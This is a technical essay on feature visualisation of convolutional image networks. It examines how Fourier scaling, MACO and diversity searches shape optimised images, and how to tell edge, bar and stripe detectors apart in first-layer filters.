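Changing from pixels to Fourier coefficients does not by itself alter the path of plain gradient ascent, because the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from an overall scale. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, claim that the Fourier form inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts. But their published algorithm uses plain gradient steps with no frequency scaling, so any suppression would have to come from its random shifts, rotations and rescalings.

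The difference comes from the scaling of the Fourier coefficients. In photographs, amplitude falls with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f, so the standard recipe multiplies each coefficient by a factor s(f) close to 1/f when it builds the image. The factor applies twice in a gradient step, because it scales both the coefficient's gradient and the resulting change to the image. For a single unit, plain gradient ascent therefore adds s(f)² · W(f) to the image at each step instead of W(f), where W is the filter's Fourier transform.

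A search in the scaled space multiplies the filter's spectrum by s(f)², the typical energy of photographs at each frequency. This is the same as multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of natural images, so the search blurs the filter just as averaging natural patches does.

Colour decorrelation does the same to colours. Olah and colleagues measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training images, then factorised the covariance matrix with a Cholesky decomposition to find independent mixtures. Suppose the three colours vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. A filter that uses only red, with colour weights (1, 0, 0), then produces a nearly grey patch with proportions (1, 0.9, 0.9). A contrast between red and green grows 28 times more slowly than an equal change in brightness. First-layer filters often respond to colour contrasts, so decorrelation can make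 them look much less colourful than their weights.

As with pixels, Adam changes the outcome. In a single-position search without shifts, every coefficient grows at about the same speed, and the image ends up with the amplitudes of a typical photograph. The filter determines only the phases, and only roughly, because Adam treats the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient separately and keeps little more than their signs.

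The result is worse when the objective is the sum of squares over a channel. The gradient with respect to each frequency's coefficient is the coefficient's current value times a constant that depends on the filter. Adam cancels this constant, so the search no longer favours the filter's preferred frequency. It amplifies the starting noise equally at every frequency the filter responds to, until a limit on the pixels makes the frequencies compete. An average of ReLU outputs guides the search more, because the ReLU links the frequencies to one another.

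### A different best image, or a different route to it?

A penalty changes which image is best, whereas preconditioning, the general name for rescaling the gradient before each step, is supposed to change only the route the search takes. But when an objective has several peaks, a different route can lead to a different peak. Olah and colleagues class their scaled Fourier space as preconditioning, and write in *Feature Visualization* that it is "hard to tell for sure" whether it merely speeds up the search or also selects certain peaks. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was heading very slowly to the same place. Yet with all other regularisation switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi also say only that the Fourier form may change which peak a search reaches.

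For a first-layer unit, a search that penalises pixel energy has one best image, a copy of the filter, and reaches it with or without the scaling. But in the scaled space, a grating with a period of 64 pixels approaches its final strength 256 times as fast as one with a period of four. If the search stops early, the image therefore shows the coarse parts of the filter but not the fine ones. This looks like an effect of regularisation, but running the search for longer would add the missing detail.

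If the program limits the size of the Fourier coefficients, low frequencies use up less of the limit, which changes the optimal image. With no limit, the result depends entirely on the path the optimisation takes and where it stops.

Under a pixel-energy limit, the best grating for A's sum of squares has a period of 6.7 pixels in any coordinates. With plain gradient ascent in the scaled space, however, the widest grating grows fastest. On a row of 64 pixels, a single cycle across the whole row grows 2.8 times as fast as the ten-cycle grating that gives the highest score. Stopping early would give a broad gradient from dark to light, without the stripes to which the filter responds most strongly.

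Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 optimisation steps on channels of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and found edge-like and Gabor-like patterns in its early layers. They read these as signs that the channels prefer particular orientations and frequencies. They are probably right about the orientations, but the frequencies are less certain because the starting noise, the optimiser and the number of steps can all affect them.

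### Fixing the amplitudes

Scaling encourages natural frequencies but doesn't enforce them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method gave images with far too much high-frequency energy when they applied it to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG. Their remedy, called MACO, fixes the amplitudes completely:

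x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and r is the average amplitude spectrum of a large set of photographs. The search can change only the phases φ. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for a penalty, since the image's energy can't grow.

For one grey-scale unit, read before the ReLU and without random changes to the image, the best phases are easy to find because they are the filter's own. They line up every grating to give the unit the largest possible weighted sum. For A, the result is a sharp dark-to-light edge at the unit, with a fine ripple beside it, and the brightness then drifts slowly back across the rest of the image. The edge is much larger than the receptive field because the amplitudes are fixed, so the search can't reduce them outside it.

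MACO's picture does not show how strongly the filter responds to each frequency. An odd-symmetric Gabor filter has the same phases as an edge at every frequency, however many stripes fit under its envelope. If we ignore the cut-off at the border of the filter, MACO therefore produces exactly the same single edge for a filter with two stripes and one with ten. Similarly, it produces a thin bright line for an even-symmetric Gabor filter. Energy-limited ascent on the pixels would have shown the stripes.

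When the objective is the sum of squares over a whole channel, MACO's gradient is zero at stride 1, ignoring the borders. By Parseval's theorem, that sum depends only on the amplitudes of the image and the filter, which are both fixed, so every choice of phases scores the same. The search therefore ends with the noise it started from. In a colour image, it could still improve the alignment between colours, but not the choice of frequency.

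Averaging after the ReLU restores a gradient. The energy of the responses is still fixed, so the average is highest when the responses are as equal in size as possible. This favours images with moderate responses everywhere over images with one strong edge.

MACO also includes random changes. Fel and colleagues add noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and take a random crop, on average 25 per cent of the image, which they resize for the network. They run 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. A crop can come from almost anywhere, so it moves the target unit across most of the image. For a first-layer filter, this removes the single edge just described. Crop size also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the percentage refers to the side of the crop, going from one standard deviation below the average to one above, or from 15 to 35 per cent,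 changes the width of the stripes that reach the filter by a factor of 2.3.

Tests of MACO on a vision transformer suggest how strongly random changes hold the search back. Without the transparency mask, which hides unimportant parts of the finished image, the images reached an average class score of 5.05. Removing the crops raised the score to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs a network would favour, while images from the older Fourier method didn't help significantly more than showing no image. The study didn't test how well MACO depicts a filter, because all the units in it stood for object classes.

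Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal some features. A filter for very fine stripes is an obvious case. To make its transparency mask, MACO averages the gradient with respect to the pixels over all steps. For a single first-layer unit without crops, that gradient is the filter, so MACO already computes the information missing from the image.

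MACO remains in use. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use it to visualise the neurons behind a classification, then match the image to a verbal description.

### Matching real images

A more recent method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), replaces maximisation with matching to reference images, such as photographs of a class or the patches that most excite a neuron. It adjusts a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the reference images. To compare two sets of activations, it sorts both and measures the difference between values of the same rank. It also adds small penalties on total variation and energy.

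They report that Fourier and MACO images of object classes are full of repeated patterns, which their method reduces. This is because a field of stripes produces many strong responses in a first-layer edge channel, while an ordinary photograph produces few. Matching the sorted values therefore penalises stripes unless the reference images have them too.

Görgün and colleagues tested object classes and neurons inside larger networks, not first-layer filters. Their definition involves matching responses in the layers before the target, but the first layer has no layers before it. One could match the channel's own responses instead. The image would contain about as many strong edges as a photograph does, but that number would be a property of the photographs rather than the filter.

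### Settings for a first-layer filter

The plainest settings are best for picturing one filter. Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels maximises the weighted sum before the ReLU at one position near the centre, with a limit or penalty on the image's total energy. That energy is measured on the normalised pixels that the network receives. The method uses no random shifts, rotations, rescaling, blurring, frequency scaling or colour decorrelation. The result should match the printed weights apart from contrast and leftover noise. If it doesn't, the program contains an error or an overlooked constraint.

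To find a channel's preferred grating, the optimisation should start from weak random noise and maximise the sum of squared responses. Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels is the better choice, with the image rescaled to the same energy after each step. For a layer with stride s, the image should be shifted at random by 0 to s − 1 pixels in each direction, so that every alignment with the sampling grid is equally likely. The largest shift is therefore one pixel in GoogLeNet and three in AlexNet, compared with up to 24 in the standard recipe.

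## Is a first-layer unit an edge detector or a stripe detector?

Whether a first-layer unit detects edges or stripes depends on how many light and dark bands its filter's weights contain. A channel image doesn't show that number, because a filter with a single edge and a filter with three full cycles can both produce a field of stripes. Telling them apart requires reading the weights or measuring how the unit responds to simple test patterns.

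The responses and ratios below for short filters and Gabor functions follow from the definition of the weighted sum. Unless stated otherwise, they assume pixel values between −1 and 1, a stride of 1 and no bias.

### What trained first layers contain

In 2020, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted the units in GoogLeNet's first five layers into families. In the first layer they found mostly Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, which respond to a change between two nearly opposite colours. *Distill*, an item about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts 85 per cent of the first layer's filters in these two groups, or about 54 of the 64, and calls the Gabor filters line detectors. The survey uses that name only for units two layers later, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a Gabor pattern.

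GoogLeNet's versions of both families are messier than those in other networks. The survey's tentative explanation is that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly. GoogLeNet predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks easier to train.

Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, both in GoogLeNet and in other vision networks. One Gabor filter detects an edge only at some offsets, and its negative detects the edge at offsets the first one misses. For the light-bar filter from the earlier examples, the weighted sum is 1.8 when a dark-to-light step lies at the left side of the bar, and −1.8 when the step lies three pixels further right, at the other side. The ReLU turns the −1.8 into zero, but the negative of the filter responds to the same step with 1.8. Later layers can combine the two outputs to recover the weighted sum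 z, including the negative values that a single ReLU would discard, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

A more recent classification comes from Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*. They trained ResNet-34 networks to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. They then printed the weights of all 64 first-layer channels and described three types:

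- smooth filters of one colour that span the whole receptive field;
- colour-opponent filters, split between two nearly complementary colours;
- Gabor-like filters, which they call edge detectors.

They didn't count the filters of each type. The classification fits the imitating networks best, especially one that learned only from the event-camera network's outputs, without the correct labels. They saw noisy, high-frequency patterns in the ordinary ResNet-34 instead.

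They also measured how alike the red, green and blue weights of a filter are, and how alike neighbouring weights are.

| ResNet-34 trained on | Correlation between colours | Correlation between neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 0.549 | 0.391 |
| Labels and event-camera network | 0.544 | 0.398 |
| Event-camera network only | 0.747 | 0.575 |

The last network's filters are greyer and smoother than the others, but smoothness doesn't distinguish edges from stripes. The correlation between neighbouring weights is the sum of their products divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 0.5 for filter A = (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) and also for a long smooth grating with a period of six pixels, because it measures how coarse a pattern is, not how many bands it has.

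Even a printed filter can mislead if the scale is wrong. Kihara and colleagues rescaled each filter they excerpted so that its lowest weight became 0 and its highest became 1. On that scale, filter A looks identical to (0, 0, 1, 2, 2), which has no negative weights and responds strongly to uniform light. Mapping zero to mid-grey, as described at the start, avoids this confusion.

Fitting a Gabor function to the weights gives a more exact description, because the fitted phase distinguishes edges from bars. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) does this for a trained first layer. The 48 filters that the function fits best include both odd filters, which look like edges, and even filters, which look like bars. This network has an extra filtering stage before the layer, without which unoriented round blobs appear among the Gabor-like filters.

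### What a channel image hides

Filter A and its negative, (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), detect edges in opposite directions. But the eight-pixel stripes that maximise A's average activation contain as many light-to-dark edges as dark-to-light ones, so both channels have the same average after the ReLU, and the same image maximises both.

Likewise, a filter that responds to red on the left and green on the right produces the same red and green stripes as one that responds to the reverse. In a layer where nearly every Gabor filter has a partner of opposite sign, this affects most of the oriented units.

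Feature visualisation also doesn't show how many cycles a filter has. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has one cycle, with a single light-to-dark edge, and repeating it gives filters with two and three cycles. Maximising the sum of squared activations over the channel produces smooth gratings with similar periods for all three filters.

| Cycles in the filter | Period of the best grating | Response to a six-pixel grating, as a share of the filter's highest response to any grating |
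|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 pixels | 97% |
| 2 | 4.2 pixels | 52% |
| 3 | 4.1 pixels | 0% |

A channel image shows only what is in the middle column, which isn't enough to work out the number of cycles. The last column clearly separates the three filters. A filter with more cycles is more selective about frequency, but a maximising image shows only the frequency that produces the strongest response, not how quickly the response falls at higher and lower frequencies.

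Feature visualisation mostly preserves a filter's orientation and preferred frequency, though stride, bias and smoothness penalties shift the frequency. But a clean grating is not evidence that the network learned a striped filter, because filters with random weights also produce gratings.

### Comparing an edge with the best patch

A simple ratio measures how close a filter is to a pure edge detector. Divide the unit's response to the best single edge by its response to the best patch of any kind. In one dimension, the ratio is

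max_j |Σ_{u ≥ j} w(u) − Σ_{u < j} w(u)| / Σ_u |w(u)|,

where j is the first pixel on the far side of the edge. The numerator tries every place for the edge and both polarities. The denominator is the response to the best patch when each pixel has its own limit.

Filter A scores 1, because its best patch is an edge. A filter made of k cycles of (1, 1, −1, −1) scores 1/k. Its best patch matches all 4k weights and gives a response of 4k, but a single edge gives at most 4 for any k, because all the light and dark bands cancel except the two next to the edge.

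A low score rules out a pure edge detector but doesn't prove that the unit prefers stripes. The light-bar filter scores 0.72, and its best patch is a single bar. The same ratio is therefore worth calculating for a bar and for a uniform field. The light-bar filter scores 1 for a bar and 0.44 for a uniform field. The filter (0, 0, 1, 2, 2) scores 1 for both an edge and uniform light, so calling it an edge detector would be wrong.

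Noise in the weights also lowers the ratio. If filter A has an extra weight of 0.2 at its left end and −0.2 at its right end, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.82, although a person would still see one edge. This matters for messy filters like GoogLeNet's, because the best patch shows every faint weight at full contrast.

For a colour filter, a straight line across the receptive field splits the filter's weights into six groups, one for each of red, green and blue on each side. Summing the weights in each group, then adding the absolute values of the six sums, gives the filter's strongest response to any pair of colours divided by that line. The edge ratio is the largest such response over all lines, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A 7×7 filter has few enough distinct lines for a computer to try them all almost instantly.

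The ratio describes the weights, but the bias can make the unit more selective. The two-cycle filter has a ratio of 0.5. With a bias of −3, its output is 1 for the best edge and 5 for the best patch, a ratio of 0.2. With a bias of −4, it still responds to stripes but not to any single edge. Because units with identical weights can behave differently, a full test should also include the ratio of outputs.

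For Gabor filters, the ratio depends mainly on how many cycles fit under the fading envelope. Write n_x for the number of cycles within one standard deviation of the envelope. Without a cut-off at the border of the filter, the ratios are:

| n_x | Odd filter (edge at the centre) | Even filter (bar at the centre) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An odd Gabor filter is almost a pure edge detector at 0.25, but by 0.5 an edge produces less than half of the filter's highest response. "Edge detector" and "stripe detector" are therefore ends of a scale, and any dividing line between them is a matter of choice.

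### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies, such as the orientation of an edge or the frequency of a grating. Neuroscientists have long used such curves to study cells. Unlike a maximising image, a tuning curve also shows how the unit responds to patterns other than the one it responds to most strongly.

A study of curve-detecting units several layers into GoogLeNet is a useful example of how to check optimised images against other evidence. For one unit, which fired in about 11 per cent of cases, the researchers labelled more than 800 natural images by hand without seeing the activations. They also drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and curvature, and recorded the response to each combination. Some drawings excited units up to 24 standard deviations above their average. The researchers also used drawings of angles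 to test whether the units responded to curves or to any line with the right orientation.

The study separated several claims that the word "detector" tends to combine:

- the pattern itself causes the response;
- the unit responds to many versions of the pattern;
- the unit has no other important function;
- related units cover the other orientations.

For a first-layer unit, the first claim is easy to check from the weights. The problems with the edge and stripe labels lie in the second and third claims.

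Filter A passes the first test, since its response peaks at 4 when a dark-to-light step reaches its centre. A gradual ramp, (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), gives 3, so the edge need not be sharp. But A also gives 4 for a light bar on a dark ground if the bar is at least two pixels wide, because only one side of the bar needs to fall at the filter's centre. Stripes with a period of eight pixels also give 4 at the right position, where the patch in A's receptive field is an edge. No measurement of this unit alone could therefore distinguish the stripes from a single edge.

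The University of Edinburgh's *Detecting bars and lines in images* makes a similar point about standard edge operators such as Sobel, which measure how quickly brightness changes in one direction. A dark line on a white page is a drop in brightness followed by a rise, and their output doesn't distinguish it from an edge. Gabor filters can respond specifically to bars of a chosen width.

A unit's response to a grating depends on phase, so measuring its frequency tuning requires showing each frequency at several phases and keeping the highest response. For a first-layer unit without a bias, these responses trace the filter's amplitude spectrum, and the width of the spectrum's peak helps to show how many cycles the filter has.

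One can also look for the important properties without choosing them beforehand. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) collects a layer's activations and finds the directions in which they vary most. It then makes images for several points along each direction to show what changes. The method recovered the known tuning dimensions of an artificial set of Gabor filters, and the paper proposes dimensions for GoogLeNet's first two layers. Such a series of images shows how the units in a layer differ, which a separate best image for each unit can't do.

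### The dispute over bars and gratings

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about cells in the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that responded to oriented edges and bars, which suggested that the cells detected these features. Others thought the cells worked more like filters for spatial frequency, in which case gratings should be the better stimulus. In 1980, Albrecht, De Valois and Thorell compared the two kinds of stimulus and concluded in favour of gratings, because the cells were more selective for the frequency of a grating than for the width of a bar.

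A weighted sum alone can produce this result. Suppose a light bar appears on a mid-grey background that contributes nothing to the sum. The filter with three cycles of (1, 1, −1, −1) has a maximum response of 2 for every bar width from two pixels up, because a wide bar can lie mostly outside the receptive field. The filter therefore has almost no preference for bar width, but its response to a smooth grating reaches 8.6 at a period of 4.1 pixels and falls to zero at six.

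A filter that contains only one edge can also respond more strongly to a grating than to a bar. Filter A gives 2 for the same bar on grey and 3.5 for its best smooth grating, but 4 for a step from full dark to full light. Which stimulus gives the largest response therefore depends on the background and on how the experimenter matches the contrast of the stimuli. Sharp frequency tuning is better evidence of several bands than a stronger response to a grating.

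Fitting Gabor functions to the cells turns the dispute into a question about numbers. *LGN-CNN* (2019) uses two measures that Ringach introduced in 2002 for cells in the macaque's primary visual cortex, V1:

n_x = σ_x f, n_y = σ_y f.

Here f is the spatial frequency, and σ_x and σ_y are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes. The first number is the n_x in the table of edge ratios, and the second measures how long the stripes are. A blob has both numbers near zero, while a field with several light and dark bands has a larger n_x. *LGN-CNN* fits the first-layer filters of a trained network in the same way and compares them with Ringach's cells on a single plot.

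*The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) describes macaque data in which some cells have round, blob-like fields and others have oriented fields with several bands. A set of Gabor functions adapted to natural images reproduces the banded fields but none of the blobs. Within that model, the statistics of natural images can account for stripes in a filter, but the model doesn't account for every cell.

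*Object recognition in primates* (2024) models V1 with Gabor filters, each cut off at 1.5 wavelengths to match the average properties of macaque cells. Each filter therefore has room for about three bands. If the bands were equally strong, the edge ratio would be exactly one third, whatever the phase. Weaker outer bands would raise it. By this measure, a typical cell in the model falls between a pure edge detector and a detector of long gratings.

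The comparison with cells is limited in the deeper layers of artificial networks because bars excite units there much less than natural images do, which makes receptive-field maps made with bars unreliable. In the first layer, the weights allow an exact check of whatever the bars suggest.

### Does an edge detector have to ignore colour and polarity?

So far, "edge" has meant a particular change, such as from dark on the left to light on the right. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a real edge detector should respond to any visible edge, whichever side is darker and whatever the colours. No single first-layer unit can meet this definition.

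They tested this on 5×5-pixel colour patches, half with a diagonal edge between two random colours and half with random noise. After 1,000 updates, a single unit trained on this task was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A small network with three first-layer filters and an output layer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy.

A single unit cannot reliably tell edges from noise, because the weighted sums of a patch and its photographic negative always lie at equal distances on either side of the same midpoint. If the unit's threshold is above that midpoint, it can respond to at most one of the two, so it misses at least half the edges when edges and their negatives are equally common. If the threshold is below the midpoint, the unit responds to at least half the noise patches. No choice of weights can therefore get more than 75 per cent right.

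Le and Kayal also tested a trained VGG-16 with edges at several orientations, picking the best unit and threshold in each layer. Accuracy was about 56 per cent for every orientation in the first layer, 60 to 63 per cent in the second and 87 to 98 per cent in the third. The paper's text says the network was trained on ImageNet, but the caption beside these results says CIFAR-10, so it is unclear which network produced them.

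They then built a first-layer unit that meets their definition. It applies the same pattern to each colour separately and adds the absolute values of the results. Using this unit in a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10 reduced the relative loss of accuracy on photographic negatives from 60.5 to 1.6 per cent, though accuracy on ordinary images fell from 82.8 to 77.5 per cent. The ordinary network had evidently used colour or polarity, which a channel image discards for an edge filter.

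Colour dependence also appears in the networks of Kihara and colleagues. They rotated the hues of an image and looked at the responses in the early layers. Many channels' responses changed a lot in the ordinary ResNet-34, including in the earliest layer shown, but few did in the network trained only on the event-camera network's outputs.

### Labels and evidence

People use optimised images of units either as labels or as evidence of what the units compute. The OpenAI survey uses them as labels, comparing them to variable names in a computer program, which replace an arbitrary number with something easier to remember. It doesn't claim that the image captures everything a unit does. An image has to meet a much higher standard to serve as evidence of what the unit computes.

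A good label should at least distinguish one unit from another. Channel images do this poorly for first-layer Gabor filters, because two filters that differ only in sign have images with the same stripes. A picture of the weights is a better label because it shows which side of the edge is dark.

A verbal label can describe a first-layer unit less well than a picture. MIT CSAIL publishes automatic labels for a network with 96 first-layer units. Each label is the concept whose region in a set of annotated images best overlaps the places where the unit is active. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Only 13 of the 96 units reach the threshold of 0.04. One of them is labelled "sky", with a score of 0.06, and five others are labelled "veined". The units labelled "banded" fall just below the threshold. A first-layer unit may well be active over much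 of the sky, but its filter can't recognise sky from a few pixels. The label describes where the unit tends to respond but gives little information about how it responds.

MathWorks' *Visualize Features of a Convolutional Neural Network* generates channel images for 36 of GoogLeNet's first-layer channels and, because the images mostly contain edges and colours, concludes that the filters "are edge detectors and color filters". This conclusion is broadly compatible with the families in the OpenAI survey, but it doesn't follow from the images. An image of stripes is full of edges whether the filter has one edge or five bands. A flat colour image doesn't establish that a filter ignores edges either, because a channel average can favour a uniform field even when the weights show a bar.

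In the printed record of that search, the activation rises by about 426 in each of the last eight of ten steps. A sum of squares would normally rise faster and faster as the contrast increased. The steady growth suggests that the pattern settled almost at once and that the remaining steps mainly increased its contrast. If so, a longer search would make the picture bolder but no more informative about the filter.

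Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, studied a network that counts bacterial colonies in small images. Its first layer has 20 filters of 5×5 pixels. For each filter they examined, they made eight images, starting from noise and using 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. They described the first-layer filters they showed as appearing to learn "simple texture-based representations", rather than as edge or stripe detectors.

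"Texture" describes the pictures fairly, but it is a doubtful description of the filters. The images are 128 pixels wide, while each filter covers only five. Filter A is also five pixels wide and contains a single edge, but it would still fill an image of that size with stripes if the search averaged its outputs over the whole channel. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether they maximised a channel or a single position. Printing the 75 weights of each filter would show how many bands it has. Their main conclusion, that colonies of different sizes look too much alike, doesn't depend on these images. They found feature visualisation uninformative and left it out of their later experiment on class imbalance.

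People can use the word "edge" just as loosely when they don't have to interpret an optimised image. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* applies cosine-phase and sine-phase Gabor filters to a picture of a zebra and describes both as tuned to vertical edges. The cosine-phase filter has a bar at its centre, while the sine-phase filter has an edge there.

Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, put fixed Gabor filters in front of several networks to help them recognise objects from new distances. They say the filter "enhances edges". In their simplest setting, the filter has a phase of zero, a wavelength of 5.66 pixels and an envelope width of 2.2 pixels, so it looks like a light bar with dark flanks. Its edge ratio is 0.49. A single light bar three pixels wide produces 91 per cent of the filter's highest possible response, so it would be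 more accurate to call it a bar detector. The odd version, which they add in another setting, has an edge ratio of 0.63.

The preprocessing keeps positive and negative responses as separate signals, like the opposite-sign pairs in trained networks. With AlexNet, average accuracy was 61.9 per cent without Gabor filters, 66.0 per cent with only the even filters, and 66.3 per cent with both even and odd filters, so the even filters, which are shaped like bars, gave nearly all of the gain. With ResNet18, the even filters alone lowered accuracy from 92.1 to 88.2 per cent, and adding the odd filters raised it to 91.1 per cent.

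A filter's appearance can also be a poor guide to how the whole network uses edges. The ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues trained on both labels and the event-camera network had almost the same first-layer correlations as the ordinary one. But when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the jointly trained network chose the shape more often than the ordinary one did, with a score of 0.375 against 0.212. Its filter weights became more like those of the other event-trained network mainly in the block of layers after the first.

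## When do stripes show that a unit ignores position?

When a first-layer unit responds to stripes, its response always depends on where the light and dark bands fall. A unit in a deeper layer can combine several first-layer filters and respond to the same stripes at any phase. Both kinds of unit can have a field of stripes as their channel image, so one can't tell from that image whether a unit ignores position. One has to compare the unit's responses to several images.

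The worked numbers are again calculated from the definitions, using filter A and two seven-pixel Gabor filters from the start: the light-bar filter and its odd-symmetric partner, (0, −0.36, −0.69, 0, 0.69, 0.36, 0).

### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the cat's primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a grating only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places. A linear filter followed by a threshold describes it well, and the filter usually resembles a Gabor function. A first-layer unit with a ReLU is therefore close to a textbook simple cell. A complex cell also prefers one orientation and spatial frequency, but it responds at any phase of the grating.

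The standard account of complex cells is the energy model, which goes back to Adelson and Bergen (1985). It takes two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their weighted sums and adds the squares:

E(x) = (g₁ · x)² + (g₂ · x)².

As a grating slides past, the two sums vary as a cos φ and a sin φ, where a is the highest sum each filter reaches. Since cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the sum of their squares, E, stays at a². E is nearly constant for the light-bar filter and its odd partner. Their highest sums for a grating with a period of six pixels are 1.89 and 1.82, so E stays between about 3.3 and 3.6 at every phase. The output of the light-bar filter alone, after a ReLU, ranges from 0 to 1.89.

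Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a different mechanism, in which a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells that prefer the same orientation but different phases. If the weights and phases are somewhat irregular, the complex cell responds at every phase, but more strongly at some than at others.

That small irregularity is enough to make activation maximisation misleading. With a perfect energy model, every phase gives the same maximum response, so different starting noise leads to different patches. But the two seven-pixel filters don't match exactly. Among patches with an energy of 1, a copy of the light bar gives E = 1.45 and a copy of the odd filter, the edge, gives 1.21. Gradient ascent strengthens the bar faster than the edge, so almost every search ends with the bar or its photographic negative, although the edge produces 84 per cent of the bar's response.

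Cadena, Weis and colleagues make the same point in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), using a simulated Hubel and Wiesel complex cell. Its response stays above 80 per cent of the maximum at all phases, yet it still has a single best image. An ordinary search therefore returns one Gabor patch whether the cell is simple or complex, and does not reveal the main difference between them.

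### Complex Gabor units in GoogLeNet

Some units in GoogLeNet's second layer behave much like complex cells. These "complex Gabor" units respond to edges of a certain orientation, and their response depends relatively little on the edge's exact position or which side is dark.

The second layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each unit has a single weight for each first-layer channel and reads all the channels at one position. It builds its tolerance by adding up several Gabor channels with similar orientations, including pairs with opposite signs. For such a pair, equal positive weights give

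max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|,

which is the same for an edge and its photographic negative.

An opposite-sign pair doesn't produce phase invariance by itself, because |z| still falls to zero twice in every cycle of a grating. A second pair of filters, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, could fill those gaps, as in the energy model. So could the max pooling between GoogLeNet's first two layers, which takes the largest response in each 3×3 block of first-layer units. These units are two pixels apart, so for a grating with a period of six pixels, neighbours in a row are a third of a cycle apart.

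The table compares these options for the six-pixel grating, without biases or the normalisation step that GoogLeNet also applies between the layers.

| What the second-layer unit adds up | Lowest response at any phase, as a share of the highest |
|---|---|
| Light-bar filter | 0% |
| Light-bar filter and its negative | 0% |
| Light-bar filter, odd filter and their negatives | 69% |
| Light-bar filter, max-pooled | 50% |
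| Light-bar filter and its negative, both max-pooled | 87% |
| Squares of the light-bar and odd filters (energy model) | 93% |

Combining max pooling with a pair of opposite-sign filters leaves only a shallow dip in the response as the stripes shift, so a network can approximate the energy model without squaring anything.

### Searching for several images at once

To find out which changes a unit tolerates, Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images together. Starting from white noise, they maximise

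Σ_i y(x_i) + α Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ min_(i≠j) d(x_i, x_j).

Here y is the unit's activation and P is the probability of the image under PixelCNN++, a model trained on natural images. The last term, the diversity term, is the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch, weighted by λ. Every image is the size of the unit's receptive field, so the search concerns one unit and not a whole channel. All the images have the same norm, half the average for natural patches, so they can't differ by contrast alone.

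Cadena and colleagues use the smallest distance between images because a high average distance doesn't guarantee that the images cover every phase. For a perfect complex cell, they expect the average to be highest when half the images take one phase and half the opposite phase. This overstates the problem, because evenly spaced phases can have a higher average. On a scale where opposite phases are 2 apart, six gratings in two clusters of three have an average distance of 1.2, while six evenly spaced gratings have 1.49. Averaging the squared distances gives 2.4 for both arrangements. The smallest distance is still the better choice because it separates them much more clearly, at 0 for the clusters and 1 for the even spacing.

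A larger λ makes the images more varied but eventually lowers the unit's activation. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest that left the average activation above a threshold. For the simulated complex cell, they set the threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum, which matches the range of its responses over all phases. For trained networks, they chose 90 per cent after inspecting the images.

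With these thresholds, even a simple cell can produce images whose stripes differ slightly in position. Its response to its preferred grating falls with the cosine of the phase error, so it stays above 90 per cent of its maximum within 26 degrees of the best phase and above 80 per cent within 37 degrees. A small shift in the stripes between images is therefore not evidence of phase invariance, and a simulated simple cell is a useful baseline.

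With λ = 0, four of the six images for the simulated complex cell converged on the same best patch. With λ = 2, all six spread evenly over the cycle. With λ = 10, some no longer excited the cell well. The simulated simple cell had no comparable range of settings where the images could vary a lot and activation stayed high.

### What counts as a different image?

*Feature Visualization* had introduced a diversity term a year earlier, but it measures difference in another way. For each image, it computes the Gram matrix of a layer's channels,

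G(i, j) = Σ_(x,y) r_i(x, y) · r_j(x, y),

where r_i(x, y) is the response of channel i at one position. It then rewards a low cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of different images, added up over all pairs.

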